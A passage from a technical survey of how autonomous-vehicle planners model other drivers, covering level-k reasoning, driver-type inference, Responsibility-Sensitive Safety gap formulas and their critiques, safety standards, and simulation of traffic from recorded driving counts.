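The level-0 driver brakes if the car ahead is close or getting closer, accelerates if there is room, and otherwise holds speed. The higher levels can also change lanes, and observe the positions and speeds of up to nine surrounding cars. Albaba and Yildiz trained these higher levels on a circular five-lane road 600 m long with 125 other cars, roughly the density in one of their recordings. For part of the training, they cut the number of other cars to 100 so the driver would meet more varied situations. Training each level took 5,000 episodes of 100 steps, about 20 hours on one computer. They stopped at level 3.

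The learning algorithm was deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the return from each action in each situation. The drivers chose with some randomness, favouring actions with higher estimates. One version received exact distances and speeds, while another, which needed less computation, received only coarse categories such as "close" and "approaching".

Albaba and Yildiz used recordings from two Californian highways, with 2,168 drivers in 15 minutes of morning traffic on US 101 and 1,835 drivers in 15 minutes of afternoon traffic on I-80. They used the US 101 data to set the distance categories and the range of accelerations, but did not fit the drivers' policies to either recording.

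For each recorded driver, they counted how often the driver took each action in each situation. They then compared these frequencies with the model's probabilities using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A situation counted as a match if the test did not reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the driver's actions came from the model. They ignored situations that a driver had met fewer than three times, or fewer than five in a stricter version. The baseline policy picks each of the seven actions with equal probability. The table gives the share of situations matched, averaged over drivers. Its baseline figures are calculated from the reported leads over the baseline.

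| Recording | Minimum visits | Level-k, exact observations | Level-k, coarse observations | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 101 | 3 | 76.7% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| US 101 | 5 | 72.7% | 34.8% | 20.5% |
| I-80 | 3 | 71.5% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| I-80 | 5 | 64.5% | 41.9% | 6.3% |

The 77% is the share of an average driver's situations in which the test found no significant difference, not the share of drivers whom the model reproduces. With three visits, the test can miss a very large difference. Suppose a driver took the fourth of the seven listed actions all three times. The driver's cumulative distribution jumps from 0 to 1 at that action, while the random policy's rises from 3/7 to 4/7, so the largest gap is 3/7. Three random choices would produce a gap at least that large more than 18% of the time, so the test would accept random choice as a model of a perfectly consistent driver. In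 an earlier version of this work, *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data*, Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues acknowledged that low visit counts make it hard for the test to reject even a "dumb" policy.

The comparison with random choice is better evidence. When Albaba and Yildiz required five visits instead of three, the model's lead on US 101 grew from 43 to 52 percentage points, as expected if the model captures something real and the stricter requirement makes the test more sensitive. Its lead on I-80 was 58 points, though nobody had used that recording to build it. This is a good result for four handwritten motives. But the test covers one decision at a time, in situations that human drivers had reached, so it doesn't show whether traffic made up of these simulated drivers would still resemble human traffic after a minute.

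### The weights and the number of levels

The modeller still has to choose the weights. Albaba and Yildiz do not give theirs, but in the earlier version, Albaba and colleagues weighted crashes most heavily, followed by effort, distance and speed. Li and colleagues gave safety violations a weight of 10,000, speed 5, and distance and effort 1 each. These weights describe rather different drivers. If a lane change adds 5 m/s, the reward for the extra speed makes up for the penalty for changing lanes within one step at the higher speed under Li and colleagues' weights, but takes at least five steps with the earlier version's order of weights and the 2020 speed scale. Both drivers seem plausible, and neither set of weights came from measurements of what drivers want.

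One reply is that the weights matter less if the resulting behaviour matches recordings, which Albaba and Yildiz's comparison was meant to test. Another is to infer the weights from data. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour close to the best choice. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a merging study that infers rewards this way and combines them with level-k reasoning. *ReWAM* keeps the levels but learns the responses at each level from expert demonstrations. Both methods derive the motives statistically and keep the expert's account of how drivers reason.

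The main argument for stopping at two or three levels is that people rarely reason more deeply in laboratory games. Li and colleagues stopped at level 2 for this reason. They also based their traffic mix of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers on a laboratory study of coordination games. Such games are very different from a merge at 20 m/s, where a driver has only seconds to decide.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) trained driving policies at five levels of reasoning for a city traffic jam with gaps of 1 to 6 m. Level-0 drivers followed a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that sometimes yields. Odd levels learned to merge and even levels learned to keep their lane. Levels 1, 3 and 5 all merged successfully in more than 90% of runs, and level 3 coped better than level 1 with drivers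 it had not met in training. Level 5 added little. Every learned policy still collided in more than 2% of runs, so deeper reasoning did not make the merge safe.

A level number also has no fixed meaning, because it depends on the level-0 rule. In *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019), level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary obstacles. They drive aggressively, as though everyone else will give way. Level-1 drivers expect this and are cautious. Level-2 drivers expect caution and behave much like level-0 drivers, so Sankar and Han use only levels 0 and 1. Albaba and Yildiz's level-0 driver instead brakes for the car ahead and never leaves the lane. If a laboratory study finds that 30% of people are level-2, we can therefore infer little about how 30% of drivers will behave. Rahmani and colleagues suggest learning the mix of reasoning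 depths from observed traffic, but a designer would still have to define level-0 first.

### Inferring a driver's level

A policy trained to respond to one level may respond badly to another, so it helps to work out which kind of driver is behind. The ego vehicle of Sankar and Han keeps a probability for each level and updates it every half second:

$$k^*=\arg\min_{k\in\{0,1\}}\big\|\gamma-\gamma^{(k)}\big\|,\qquad \tilde P(k^*)=P(k^*)+\Delta P,\qquad P(k)=\frac{\tilde P(k)}{\tilde P(0)+\tilde P(1)}.$$

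Here $\gamma$ is the acceleration and steering angle that the other driver chose, and $\gamma^{(k)}$ is the prediction for a level-$k$ driver. The program adds a constant $\Delta P$ to the probability of the level with the closer prediction, then rescales both probabilities to sum to 1. If both levels predict the same action, the probabilities stay the same.

The ego vehicle starts out certain that every driver is level-0, the aggressive kind. Suppose $\Delta P$ is 0.2 and the driver behaves cautiously each time. The probability of level-0 falls to $1/1.2 = 0.83$ after one observation, then to 0.69, 0.58 and 0.48, so it takes two seconds to drop below half. Bayes' rule could never change a belief that started at certainty. The simpler rule can, but it adds the same $\Delta P$ whether one prediction fits slightly better or far better.

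The planner leaves a margin for the other car's possible positions, and part of this margin shrinks as the other driver becomes less likely to be level-0. In simulated lane changes, this adaptive planner collided in 2% of runs and changed lanes in 93%. A planner with no margin collided in 21% and changed lanes in 78%, while one that always kept the full margin collided in 1% but changed lanes in only 75%. All the simulated human drivers were cautious, so the test never included an aggressive driver whom the planner might misclassify as cautious.

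### Hidden driver types

Drivers may also differ in temperament, which the ego vehicle can treat as a hidden part of the state in a partially observable Markov decision process. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, tested this on a four-lane freeway where the ego vehicle had to move from the rightmost to the leftmost lane within 1,000 m. The other cars followed the IDM and MOBIL, with eight parameters that varied between drivers from "timid" to "aggressive" extremes. The desired speed ranged from 27.8 m/s for the most timid driver to 38.9 m/s for the most aggressive, and the desired gap from 2 seconds to 1 second. The weight a driver gave to others' acceleration ranged from equal to their own for the most timid to zero for the most aggressive.

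For each nearby car, the ego vehicle keeps up to 5,000 guesses at the full set of hidden parameters. Every 0.75 seconds, it simulates the car under each guess and gives more weight to guesses whose simulated speed is close to the observed speed. It multiplies a guess's weight by 0.05 if the simulated lane is wrong. It then draws a new set from these guesses, favouring those with high weights.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer ran 5,000 simulations for each planner and setting. Collisions were impossible by design, so they counted a run as unsafe if any car braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s. A planner that assumed every driver was average often reached the target lane but caused many unsafe situations. One that assumed each driver's temperament changed at random at every step was safer but reached the lane in at most 80% of runs. Compared with these two, the planner that allowed for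 its remaining uncertainty about each driver typically halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by half.

A simpler planner was enough when drivers' traits were correlated. When a single number for aggressiveness set all eight parameters, the planner could infer the rest from the driver's visible behaviour. A planner that used only its average guess then did nearly as well as one that knew the true values, but it did clearly worse when the traits were independent. Recorded data, which this experiment did not use, would be needed to tell whether fast drivers on real roads also keep short gaps and refuse to yield.

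### A driver who fits neither type

In the merge example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the other driver is 40 m behind at 25 m/s. Suppose the ego vehicle considers only the two extreme types from the 2019 study by Bouton and colleagues, drivers who yield and drivers who ignore the merging car. With the IDM parameters used earlier, a driver who yields treats the merging car as already in front, brakes at 4.6 m/s² and slows to 22.7 m/s after half a second. A driver who ignores it accelerates at 0.8 m/s² and reaches 25.4 m/s in the same time.

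Bouton and colleagues allow for errors in these predictions by assuming a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s for speed. They do the same for position, which this example leaves out. If the ego vehicle starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type and then observes a speed of 23 m/s, the probability that the driver is yielding becomes

$$\theta' = \frac{e^{-0.3^2/2}}{e^{-0.3^2/2}+e^{-2.4^2/2}} = \frac{0.956}{0.956+0.056} = 0.94.$$

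If ignoring drivers always close the gap, the observation raises the value of moving over from 0 to 0.89, using the invented rewards from the earlier example. Waiting is worth 0.5, so the ego vehicle should now move over.

If the other driver instead makes room gently, braking at 0.31 m/s², just enough to avoid a collision, its speed after half a second is 24.85 m/s. This is much closer to the prediction for an ignoring driver, so the probability of yielding falls from 0.5 to 0.10 and the ego vehicle waits. It misjudges a cooperative driver because the only yielding type in its model brakes far harder than necessary. Bayes' rule only compares the listed types, so it cannot show that all of them are wrong. Here the mistake only causes a delay, but it would be more dangerous to misjudge a driver who braked briefly for some other reason and then accelerated.

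One remedy is to let drivers vary more. In 2020, Bouton and colleagues trained each level in traffic that mixed all the lower levels. Köprülü and Yıldız let a driver switch levels during an encounter. They first train the ordinary levels, then use traffic with a random mix of levels to train a driver who picks one of those levels to follow at each step. In a merge based on the I-80 recordings, they report more realistic results than with fixed levels.

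Designers can also have the planner assume a wider range of driver temperaments than they expect it to meet. When Sunberg and Kochenderfer made the simulated drivers more extreme than the planner assumed, up to twice the assumed range, performance fell markedly. Performance fell only slightly when the planner assumed a wider range than the true one, so they recommend erring on the wide side.

That advice helps only if the true driver is a more extreme version of the assumed ones. In this merge, even Sunberg and Kochenderfer's most aggressive driver would brake at about 1.5 m/s², nearly five times as hard as the gentle driver, once the ego vehicle counted as the leader. They consider the driver model the main weakness of their study, since the IDM and MOBIL were built to simulate large-scale traffic flow, and suggest using models learned from data.

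## Assuming only limits on what other drivers will do

A planner that sorts drivers into types can misjudge anyone who fits none of them, such as the gentle driver in the last example. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a design whose safety would not depend on classifying drivers correctly. The car learns its tactics from experience, without a theory of how other drivers decide. A separate program, which is fixed rather than learned, rejects dangerous paths. A year later, they reduced that program's assumptions about other drivers to a few limits, such as how hard a driver may brake.

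### Learning without a theory of other drivers

Human drivers do not fit the Markov assumption well. A driver who has just let two cars in may refuse a third, even though the positions and speeds are the same as before. This is a problem for algorithms that learn the value of each action in each state, such as the deep Q-learning that Albaba and Yildiz used. That value is well defined only if the state contains everything relevant to the future.

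The proof that policy gradient methods don't need the assumption is short. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy's neural network, and $\bar s$ for a complete drive of $T$ steps. The probability of that drive is

$$P_\theta(\bar s)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Pr[s_t\mid \bar s_{1:t-1}]\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first factor covers the vehicle physics and the other drivers, and it may depend on everything that has happened since the drive began. The second is the policy's own choice. To improve the policy, the algorithm needs to know how the expected return changes with $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The first factors do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero, which leaves

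$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\bar s)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

After a drive, the program can compute everything inside the brackets from the return and the probabilities its policy gave to each action. Averaged over many drives, the result is the true gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present this as an observation about a well-known proof, not as a new theorem.

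The cancellation holds only if other drivers' behaviour depends on $\theta$ solely through their responses to what the ego vehicle does. If the other cars ran live copies of the policy, changing $\theta$ would also change their behaviour directly, and the formula would leave out that effect.

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong each time, and the scatter grows with the length of the drive. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score, from the return. This doesn't bias the estimate as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action just chosen, but it does little to reduce the scatter caused by rare crashes.

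### A penalty too rare to learn from

Suppose a crash happens with probability $p$ per drive and scores $-r$, while every other drive scores between −1 and 1. Crashes then subtract $pr$ from the average score per drive. If $p$ is one in a billion and $r$ is 100 million, they subtract only 0.1. Say a completed overtaking manoeuvre scores 1 and an abandoned one −1. A policy that accepts this risk and completes another 10% of its manoeuvres gains 0.2, so it scores higher on average than one that never crashes. To make the safer policy score higher, the designer has to set $r$ well above $1/p$.

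A penalty that large makes the return extremely noisy. The variance is the average of the squared return minus the square of the average return. Crashes contribute $pr^2$ to the first part, and the second part is at most $(pr+1-p)^2$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}[R]\;\ge\; pr^2-(pr+1-p)^2\;\approx\; pr^2.$$

With $p=10^{-9}$ and $r=10^{10}$, the first term is $10^{-9}\times10^{20}=10^{11}$, and the subtracted term is only about 121. The standard deviation is therefore about 316,000, even though the return almost always lies between −1 and 1. On average, the program would drive a billion times before its first crash. It would need about 100 billion drives to estimate its average return with a standard error of 1, and the gradient is even harder to estimate.

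The 2019 merging policy of Bouton and colleagues lost 1 point for a collision, a small penalty that was easy to learn from in three million steps. But a policy that collides in 0.6% of runs scores only about 0.01 points less per run, on average, than one that always merges safely, so improving further would barely increase its reward.

The argument is convincing when the reward penalises only crashes. Designers can also penalise short gaps or hard braking, which happen often enough to learn from, as Lin and colleagues did. But someone then has to decide which gaps are too short, and that decision is already a hand-written safety rule. Because the rule is part of the reward, the policy can break it when driving faster earns more reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues moved the rule outside the learning to prevent this.

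Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, describe a related difficulty with learning from recordings. They analyse a small network that learns from one very common situation, which has two equally correct actions, and many rare situations, which have one each. Each common example shows only one of the two correct actions, chosen at random, which disturbs what the network has learned about the rare situations. The number of training examples needed for a rare situation with probability $p$ grows as $1/p^2$, so a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many. They conjecture that deeper networks do worse, but accept that their result doesn't rule out systems that learn to drive entirely from data.

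### Desires and hard constraints

In the 2016 design, a learned policy chooses "Desires", and a planner that does not learn turns them into a path. The Desires are a target speed, a sideways position, and a label for each nearby car. On a four-lane road, the position can be the centre of any lane or the line between any two lanes. The labels are "give way", "take way" and "offset" (keeping clear of the other car's path altogether).

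The planner looks for the path with the lowest penalty over the next second, in ten steps of 0.1 s. The penalty grows as a path departs further from the target speed and position. For a car labelled "give way", the ego vehicle should reach the point where their paths cross at least half a second after the other car, and for "take way" at least half a second before it. Suppose a candidate path reaches that point after 0.6 s and the other car gets there after 0.8 s. The 0.2 s lead is 0.3 s short of what "take way" requires, so the penalty under that label is 0.3. Under "give way" it is 0.7, because the ego vehicle arrives 0.7 s too early.

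The hard constraints apply whatever the Desires are. The planner rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another car is predicted to be at about the same time. So the planner still has to predict what other drivers will do, though only for one second, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not specify how.

One second is also too short to guarantee much. In the merge from earlier sections, the ego vehicle moves over at 20 m/s, 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. After a second the gap is still 35 m, so the path passes the check. But if the ego vehicle then had to brake hard, the driver behind might be unable to stop in time.

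Choosing the Desires is a large problem in its own right. With eight cars nearby, there are 6,561 ways to label them and seven sideways positions, so the policy would have to choose among 45,927 combinations and a speed ten times a second. The designers therefore broke the choice into a sequence of small ones, which they call an option graph:

1. Is the car in the merging area or still approaching it?
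2. Should it stay in its lane or change to the left or right?
3. If it wants to change, should it "go" to the centre of the next lane, "push" by aiming for the lane marking, or "stay" for now?
4. Should it keep its speed, accelerate or decelerate?
5. Which label should each nearby car get? The same network labels them one at a time.

This also shortens the drives from which the policy learns. A complete merge takes about 25 seconds, or 250 decisions, but once the policy has chosen to change lanes and "go", the next two or three seconds are enough to judge the labels. The estimate therefore covers 20 to 30 decisions and has a much lower variance.

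The choice of training traffic still matters. The "push" option, for example, is useful only if other drivers respond to a car that edges towards the lane marking, and IDM drivers do not.

### The double-merge demonstration

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the design on a double merge, where two roads join and then separate, and some cars from each side must cross to the other. A car that doesn't cross in time ends up on the wrong road. Each car observed the lanes and the position, speed and heading of every car within 100 m. At 300 m before the merging area, it was told which side it needed to reach. The reward counted success, smoothness and the comfort of people in the surrounding vehicles.

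The policy first learned to imitate human drivers from recordings, which contained the paths people drove but not their choices in the option graph. Some choices were easy to infer, since the car that went first had evidently taken way. For the others, training made the recorded path as probable as possible, and the network learned the steps in between.

The researchers then used policy gradient training in a simulator that also started from imitation. They divided the cars into two groups and trained one group while keeping the other's policy fixed, then swapped the groups, for ten rounds. The traffic in this demonstration was therefore partly statistical and partly the product of self-play.

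They published videos of the result but no collision rates or comparisons with other methods. The imitation data and much of the software were proprietary, and they call the work a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. The case for the 2016 design therefore rests mainly on argument.

### The worst reasonable driver

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as a stronger replacement for the one-second check. The three developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into them, and could be sure of avoiding this only by not driving. People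 are able to drive because they assume that others will behave within reasonable limits.

RSS turns this into five rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The rule about the car in front has an exact form. If the rear car drives at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

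$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

We assume that the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The rear driver responds after a time $\rho$, may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during that time, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's stopping distance. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

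When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear driver must make the "proper response", which is to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a driver who always does this never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, and the response ends it without a collision, so the next dangerous period also starts from a safe gap. The proof needs only the limit on the front car's braking, with no prediction of where that car is going. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed the safety of motion along the lane with a computer-checked proof.

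RSS is an unusual expert-knowledge approach because it only separates reasonable behavior by other drivers from unreasonable behavior, and treats all reasonable behavior as possible. The IDM, by contrast, gives one acceleration for each situation, and a level-k model gives a probability for each action.

Its inventors had another reason to avoid a complete model of traffic. They consider a simulator as hard to validate as the driving policy itself, because a simulator that estimates one policy's crash rate perfectly can still be wrong for the next. A new policy might, once in 100 million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers, and nobody would have modelled their reaction because the old policy never provoked it.

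### Refusing the 40 m gap

In the merge, the ego vehicle would become the front car, so the limits on the rear car describe the human driver behind. Suppose that driver responds within 1 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in the meantime and then brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, while the ego vehicle might have to brake at 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min}=25+1+\frac{27^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}=25+1+91.1-25=92.1\ \text{m}.$$

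The gap is 40 m, so the ego vehicle has to wait. If it moved over and immediately made an emergency stop, it would come to rest after 25 m. The driver behind would then have 65 m to stop but would need 117 m, and would hit the ego vehicle at about 20 m/s.

RSS also determines which driver has to act. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and sideways. Here they are already too close along the road, so only the sideways distance between them keeps them safe. If the ego vehicle began to move over, it would have to stop moving sideways. If it had moved over when the gap behind it was more than 92 m, the driver behind would have had to brake once the gap became too short.

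In an earlier example with invented rewards, moving over had an average reward of $1-2p$, where $p$ is the probability that the other driver closes the gap, and waiting had a reward of 0.5. With RSS as a hard constraint, the ego vehicle waits whatever $p$ is. If drivers close the gap 10% of the time, the constraint lowers the average reward by 0.3 per merge. But if drivers close the gap 10% of the time in the simulator and 40% of the time on real roads, a policy trained in the simulator would move over and receive an average reward of 0.2 on real roads. The constraint would make it wait, raising the reward by 0.3 to 0.5.

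### How much caution

The 92 m requirement looks excessive for this merge, because steady braking at 0.31 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision if the ego vehicle kept its speed. With the same limits and both cars at 25 m/s, RSS also requires more distance than the familiar two-second rule, 78 m compared with 50 m.

Much depends on the limits, as the required gap in the merge shows when one assumption changes at a time:

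| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Limits as above | 92 m |
| Driver behind takes 2 s to respond | 134 m |
| Driver behind does not accelerate while responding | 78 m |
| Driver behind can brake at only 2 m/s², as on a slippery road | 183 m |
| Driver behind brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 47 m |
| Ego vehicle never brakes harder than 4 m/s² | 67 m |

None of these changes alone makes 40 m acceptable, but combining two of them does. If the driver behind does not accelerate while responding and then brakes at 8 m/s², the required distance falls to 39 m.

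Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reject the rule that a careful driver must never make anyone else slow down, because a car that followed it would block traffic. They allow a car without priority to enter as long as the car with priority can stop in time. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, also lists agile driving among its goals. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that a robotic car can respond faster and brake more effectively than a person, which would shorten its safe distance. This helps when the ego vehicle follows another car, but in the merge the person behind has to brake.

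Dense traffic is the hardest case. At 5 m/s, the limits above require a gap of 10.6 m behind the ego vehicle, but some gaps in the 2019 experiment by Bouton and colleagues were under 2 m. A car that obeyed RSS there could merge only after another driver made room, so it would need skill at getting drivers to do that, which RSS does not provide. Waiting also has risks. Experts quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) warned that staying behind another vehicle may be safe at first but become more dangerous the longer the car hesitates.

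### Limits that nobody can measure

The formula requires the braking ability of cars that the ego vehicle has not encountered before. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines this problem as part of a joint project to test and improve RSS. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit, and worn or overheated brakes lower it. Slopes, bends and ice also change it, sometimes during a stop. If the ego vehicle always assumed the worst case for every factor, it would keep a distance suited to an icy hill even when the road was dry and flat, and few people would want to use it.

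They also found that the formula misses a case. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car before either stops. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 4 m/s², while the rear driver holds a constant speed for 1 s before responding, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, yet the rear car gains 4 m on the front car before their speeds match. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the front car can brake harder. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula that covers it.

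One way to choose the limits is to estimate them from recorded traffic, for example by taking a braking rate that only one driver in 10,000 exceeds. The guarantee then holds only with some probability, and Koopman and colleagues object that calling such a value the worst case "simply buries the problem". They suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry and flat or wet and steep, with strict limits for each. The proof stays exact within each set, but it is uncertain whether the car has correctly identified which set applies.

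The inventors of RSS wanted regulators to set the limits, because the limits determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. So far, standards have only partly set these limits. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether a driver should expect a pedestrian on the pavement to jump into the road at any moment, or to do only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. According to IEEE's *WG* page, a companion document, IEEE 3321, describes ways to find values or ranges for the assumptions. Neither document guarantees that a system is safe. IEEE (2026) reports that IEEE 3321 appeared in April 2025 and that an amendment in May 2026 added further scenarios and road users to IEEE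 2846. The eight companies that vote in the working group include Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox, but not Mobileye.

### Drivers who break the limits

RSS is meant to prevent all collisions if everyone follows its rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to do so at all times, and instead uses RSS to decide who was responsible for a crash. A driver who speeds up to keep the ego vehicle out after the response time has passed breaks an assumption of the merge calculation.

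Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer with the fifth rule. If another driver fails to respond properly, the ego vehicle must brake or swerve to avoid the collision, provided that this does not break its duties towards anyone else. The vehicle plans the manoeuvre on the assumption that the other driver will carry on as they are. The rule covers many ordinary mistakes, but it again requires a prediction of what the other driver will do, and that prediction is crude.

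A policy designed only to avoid blame might also miss chances to help other people. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can hold a driver responsible for departing from the proper response even when the departure helped others.

### From formula to road

European and UN rules use a related idea, a reference driver whose performance an automated car should match. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes two such drivers in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. One comes from Japanese experts and depends on reaction time. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model from the European Commission's research centre, builds on RSS but, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023),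 does not make the car brake very sharply or often.

Such rules can be far less strict than RSS. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a model, based on one clause of Regulation 157, in which a car brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.35 s. If the car ahead keeps its speed, a car closing at 5 m/s needs a gap of only 3.8 m to slow to that speed in time. RSS requires 92 m in the merge mostly because it allows for a slower human response, gentler braking and an emergency stop by the ego vehicle.

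Reference drivers also help determine which crashes count against an automated car. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) discusses the legal requirement that such a car cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, and points to statistics as a way to determine what is foreseeable. To determine what is preventable, *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays simulated crashes with the Fuzzy Safety Model controlling the tested car's brakes, and counts a crash as preventable if it no longer happens. Because the car can only brake along its recorded path, the method misses crashes that swerving would have avoided.

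In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, a common set of safety requirements (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation relies on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer that assumes limits like those in RSS would presumably have to defend them in its safety case.

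Reinforcement learning researchers use similar rules as "shields", programs that check each action and replace unsafe ones. According to *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025), shields are appealing because methods that build safety limits into the learning itself struggle to enforce them strictly. But a shield needs a way to identify unsafe actions. The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees safety throughout training only if its user already knows how the safety-relevant parts of the world behave. In a merge, that includes the driver behind, so the designer again needs a model of other drivers or at least limits on what they will do. Shields are still fairly new to realistic driving simulators. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that tests them in the CARLA simulator, describes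 its work as the first use of shields for collision avoidance in such simulators.

Mobileye still separates learning from safety much as the 2016 design did. According to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), the company trains its driving policy by self-play, while formal safety layers govern safety-critical control. Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year* lists an RSS-based driving policy among the parts of Volkswagen's ID. Buzz robotaxi. The approach is in use, but that is weak evidence that its assumed limits are right. In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system after a year-long review. As Mobileye (2026) describes it, the review examined the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities; it did not test whether 4 m/s² is a fair assumption about the driver behind.

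## Traffic as a fixed probability distribution

RSS separates reasonable from unreasonable driving but does not specify how common either is. In the merge, the ego vehicle's best choice depended on the probability that the driver behind closes the gap. The most direct way to estimate that probability is to record many merges and count how often this happens.

Counting what drivers do requires no assumptions about how selfish they are, how far ahead they reason or how hard they are willing to brake. The counts also include drivers who are tired, lost or looking at a phone. The probabilities stay fixed while the ego vehicle learns, which avoids training it among drivers who are learning too. By contrast, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that SUMO's standard drivers follow hand-written rules designed to avoid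 crashes, so a safety test among them would miss many of the crashes that other people cause.

### Counting what drivers do

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built highway traffic almost entirely from counts. They used recordings from two University of Michigan projects that had fitted ordinary cars with sensors, and kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s in daylight on dry roads. This left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. They divided a driver's options into 33 actions: a lane change to either side, and 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s². The probability of action $u$ in situation $s$ is then

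$$\hat P(u\mid s)=\frac{N(s,u)}{N(s)},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times the recordings contain that situation and $N(s,u)$ the number of times the driver responded with $u$. Every second, each simulated car looks up its situation and draws an action with these probabilities.

Over 20,000 km of simulation, the speeds and gaps closely matched the recordings. Feng and colleagues also simulated IDM drivers that other researchers had calibrated in Virginia and Shanghai, and judged the resulting distributions unnatural. They did not have the recordings used for those calibrations, so they could not measure how much the IDM traffic differed from real traffic.

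The table of counts quickly runs short of data. A lane change near two other cars depends on at least two gaps and three speeds. Dividing each of these into only ten categories gives 100,000 possible situations, about seven for every lane change in the recordings. Most of the table would be empty, so researchers have to merge categories or fill the empty cells with a fitted model.

Simulated drivers have no consistent temperament, because each one draws a new action every second. Suppose one real driver in ten refuses to make room throughout an encounter. The table then correctly lists 10% of drivers as refusing at any given second. But a simulated driver who draws independently each time refuses for five seconds in a row with probability $0.1^5$, or once in 100,000 encounters, so stubborn drivers almost disappear from the simulated traffic. Speeds and positions may supply some of the missing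 information, since a driver who has just accelerated is now going faster, but they can't supply all of it.

### Drawing arrivals, gaps and parameters

A modeller can fit distributions to a few quantities and use a formula for the rest, instead of counting every action. Modellers usually start with arrivals. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) add cars at the entrances to a simulated roundabout using a Poisson process, in which cars arrive independently at a fixed average rate of $\lambda$ per second. The probability of waiting more than $t$ seconds for the next car is then $e^{-\lambda t}$.

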